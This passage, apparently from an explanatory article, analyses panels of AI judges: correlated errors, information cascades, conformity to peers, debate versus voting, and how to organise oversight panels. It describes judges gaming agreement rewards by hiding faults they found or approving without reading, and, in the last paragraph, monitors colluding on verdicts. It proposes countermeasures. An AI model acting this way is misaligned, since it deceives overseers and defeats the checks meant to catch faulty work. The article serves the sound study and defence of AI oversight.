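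Most of the loss isn't explained by the ambiguity of some of these items, on which a "wrong" judge may have sided with a minority of the annotators. On items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges.

Other panels have similar results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested judges that predict the winner of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on real users. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping data.

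| Panel | Votes | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows*: repeated votes from one judge | 16 | 0.34 to 0.51 (correlation of votes) | 1.9 to 2.6 |
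| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In the A/B study, judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they did with the real outcomes.

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Five judges who are each right 80% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67 votes, whatever the pattern of their errors. If they share one verdict on a random half of the cases and judge the rest separately, the majority is right 87% of the time. If their errors are instead concentrated in a few cases that nearly every judge gets wrong, the majority is right about 82% of the time, under the statistical model that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applies to AI juries.

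This may be why studies differ on whether panels are worthwhile. The SynthAVE panel outperformed all of its members. On two of Kohli's other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it. An organiser needs cases with known answers to find out which judge is best and whether the panel beats it.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the SynthAVE panel, the average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using five votes instead of one raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

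Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset about safety, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

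### How judges lose information by answering in turn

Judges who see each other's verdicts also make correlated errors, even if every judge is honest and reasons perfectly. The economist Abhijit Banerjee described this kind of herding in 1992. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar theory that year and called the result an information cascade.

Three hypothetical judges review a piece of code in turn. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Half of all submissions are sound, and each judge's own reading of the code is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

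1. Judge 1 thinks the code is sound and approves it.
2. Judge 2 also thinks it is sound and approves it. If Judge 2 had found a fault, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and it would have followed its own reading. Its approval therefore still tells the others what it found.
3. Judge 3 finds a fault. But the earlier approvals reveal two readings in the code's favour, against one. The odds that the code is sound are 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1, so Judge 3 approves it too.

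Judge 3 would have approved the code whatever it had found, so its vote adds no information. Every later judge is in the same position and will also approve. If 15 judges approve in this way, the chance that the code is sound is still 16 in 17, or 94%, the same as after the first two votes.

Letting judges see earlier verdicts reduces accuracy more when there are more judges. With five judges, the majority is right 94% of the time if verdicts are sealed and 93% if the judges answer in turn, seeing the verdicts before theirs. With 15 judges, the figures are 99.6% and 94%.

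Judge 3 made the best decision it could, but whoever counts the votes is worse off. Asking the judges for probabilities instead of votes would preserve more information. Judge 3 would report an 80% chance that the code is sound after finding a fault and 98% after finding none, so later judges could work out what it had found. This works only if all the judges combine the evidence correctly.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how real models behave when they choose in turn. Agents based on 13 models recommended songs from a list of 48 new ones after reading the lyrics. Some saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and others saw no counts. For all 13 models, when the counts were sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents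 that saw no counts did.

In an earlier experiment with people, the song rankings moved back towards the independent rankings in 15 of 16 groups. The AI groups showed no consistent correction, although more capable models herded less. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how judges would behave, because songs are a matter of taste and the people had listened to music and downloaded it rather than reading lyrics.

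### What language models do when others disagree

Questions with right answers test more directly whether models abandon good judgements. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each of 11 models answered alone, then again after reading answers from six scripted peers. The results below are averages for the largest model in each of five series.

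| What the peers did | Originally correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Gave the same wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Gave right answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one | 31.3% |
| Gave wrong answers in earlier rounds, then the right one | 47.2% |

The last row shows that models can also make errors by distrusting their peers. After seeing their peers make mistakes, the models often rejected a correct answer they had chosen when working alone. A panel that remembers earlier cases could therefore do worse than one that starts afresh each time.

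Larger models were more independent. The smallest Qwen2 model kept 19.6% of its originally correct answers under both kinds of history, while the largest kept 57.6%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

Peers can also correct mistakes. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both effects with four small open-weight models. Each model answered a question, read six scripted peer answers and then answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six peers were correct, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose much less, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

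The experiment may exaggerate the difference because the peers gave no reasons, which a model might need to solve a problem it had missed, and because the questions that models initially got wrong were probably harder. The models also varied widely in how often they were misled. Unanimously wrong peers misled Qwen2.5-7B on 95.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, but Gemma-2-9B on only 18.4%.

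Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful changes to their answers only when all the peers were wrong. Asking them to reflect before finalising an answer made them less likely to change it, whether the change would have helped or harmed.

### When discussion beats a plain vote

Discussion is worth adding only if it beats a vote on the overseers' first answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two using five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72% for a single copy, 77% for a vote without discussion, and 74% for the best discussion format. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%.

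For Qwen, the whole difference between voting and discussion comes from one set of arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six sets, both methods averaged 73%. For Llama, voting still led by about two points excluding the arithmetic set.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a simple model. Each agent starts with some belief in the correct answer, say 70%, and adds its peers' answers to its own evidence. The peers are copies of the same agent, so 70% of their answers are correct on average, and the agent's expected belief stays at 70%. Some groups drift towards the right answer and others away from it. A vote among five independent answers, by contrast, is right 84% of the time. Discussion makes the answers less independent, so a vote held afterwards gains less.

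In the model, agents count their peers' answers and ignore the reasons behind them. Discussion helps more when one judge has found something the others can check. Suppose only one of five judges notices that a program deletes the wrong file. A plain vote would approve the program four to one, but if that judge points to the faulty line, the others can look at it and change their verdicts.

Discussion did help on some question sets. Qwen's accuracy on professional medicine rose from 79.4% with voting to as much as 81.6%, and on common-sense questions from 83.0% to 85.7%. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion raised the medical score from 82.4% to 84.2%. These gains are small, and the researchers tried several discussion formats, so the best format's score may be partly due to luck.

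Carro and colleagues give clearer evidence that discussion can help different models. In the 2026 study described earlier, panels of three or seven AI judges read a debate, recorded a verdict and then discussed it. The researchers had given some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one, with one group larger by a single judge, which kept average accuracy close to 50%.

- In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised the judges' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could have been chance.
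- Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered the group's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where most judges had started with the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.
- Judges in the minority changed their verdicts far more often than those in the majority, by 25.1% to 8.2% in panels of three copies. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

In the seven-copy panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct verdict about twice as often as they gave up a wrong one. In the mixed panels of seven, by contrast, wrong minority judges changed their minds more often than correct ones (27.8% versus 11.1%). The judges in those panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from using different models. Discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

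### Why agreement is a bad reward

Rewarding judges for agreeing discourages them from examining submissions, even when the rest of the panel is honest. If 5% of submissions are faulty and the other judges always reach the right verdict, a judge that approves everything without reading it will match the panel 95% of the time, while one that reads every submission and is right 90% of the time will match it only 90% of the time.

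A judge that finds a subtle fault also has a reason to hide it. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that most of the others will notice the fault, approving the code gives it an 80% chance of earning the reward for matching the majority. Peer prediction removes the reward for always giving the same verdict, but a judge can still gain by predicting how the others will react to each case.

Developers sometimes train a model in a similar way, by sampling several answers to a question and rewarding those that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong.

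*JURY-RL* (2026) explains that a common training method also punishes dissent more as agreement grows. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If nine of 16 answers agree, each dissenting answer receives −1.1. If 15 agree, the sole dissenter receives −3.9, while each of the others receives only +0.26.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority rewards helped only models with extra training in mathematics. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved at science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output.

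Majority rewards can still work if the mistakes are unrelated. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that, across five models, majority rewards and correct rewards pushed a model's parameters in essentially the same direction. Each update combines many questions, so unrelated errors largely cancel. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct rewards didn't change the direction, but reversing 30% based on answer length did.

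These studies trained models on votes among their own answers, rather than training judges on a panel's verdicts. But the condition Wilson and colleagues identify is worrying for panels, because AI judges often make the same errors.

### A working procedure

An organiser can keep the judges' independent evidence and still let them learn from each other:

1. Each judge examines the case in a separate session and submits a verdict, a probability and its main reason. The organiser seals these until every judge has answered.
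2. The organiser releases all the reasons at once and lets the judges discuss them, without requiring a consensus. Each judge then gives a second verdict.
3. The organiser keeps both sets of verdicts. The first shows what the judges found separately, and the second shows what the discussion changed.
4. Among the real cases, the organiser includes some with known answers, both sound and faulty, which the judges can't recognise as tests.
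5. The organiser uses the results on these cases to measure how strongly the judges' errors are related and to decide how to combine the votes.

Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 cases with known answers. That many cases can be enough to detect strong dependence, even between accurate judges. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time should both be wrong on about two of 200 cases if their errors are independent, and on about 11 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

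The organiser can use the same cases to test whether discussion helps. If discussion corrects 18 of the panel's verdicts and makes 10 correct ones wrong, the net gain is eight, with a standard error of about five, so it could easily be luck. At that rate, it would take around 350 cases for the gain to reach two standard errors. Until the evidence is clearer, the organiser should use the verdicts given before discussion for routine decisions and look more closely at cases where discussion changed a verdict.

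A weighting rule can stop a group of similar judges from dominating a panel. If the errors of *m* equally accurate judges have a correlation of *r* with each other but are uncorrelated with those of the rest of the panel, each of the *m* judges gets a weight of 1/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). Three versions of one model with a correlation of 0.9 would each get 0.36 of a vote, or 1.07 together, so two independent judges could outvote them.

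Weighting has helped little in practice. The best stable method Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among four voting rules using a small set of trusted examples, and it chose a plain majority on all eight outside datasets. An organiser should therefore start with a plain majority and change it only if another rule does better on known cases.

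Measuring how much overseers depend on each other is more useful for deciding how far to trust their agreement. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that identifies approvals at high risk of shared error and checks the approved claims against sources instead of asking more judges. An organiser comparing two AI systems should also treat each case, rather than each vote, as one observation. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' votes on 100 cases as 1,000 separate observations, they found a significant difference in 79% of their samples for one type of question. Counting each case once reduced this to 52%.

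Sealing verdicts can't stop monitors from agreeing on them beforehand. The organiser can make this harder by using monitors from different developers, removing their means of communication and varying which ones review each case. People should also check a random sample of the cases that every monitor approved, because monitors that coordinate successfully will produce no disagreement to investigate.
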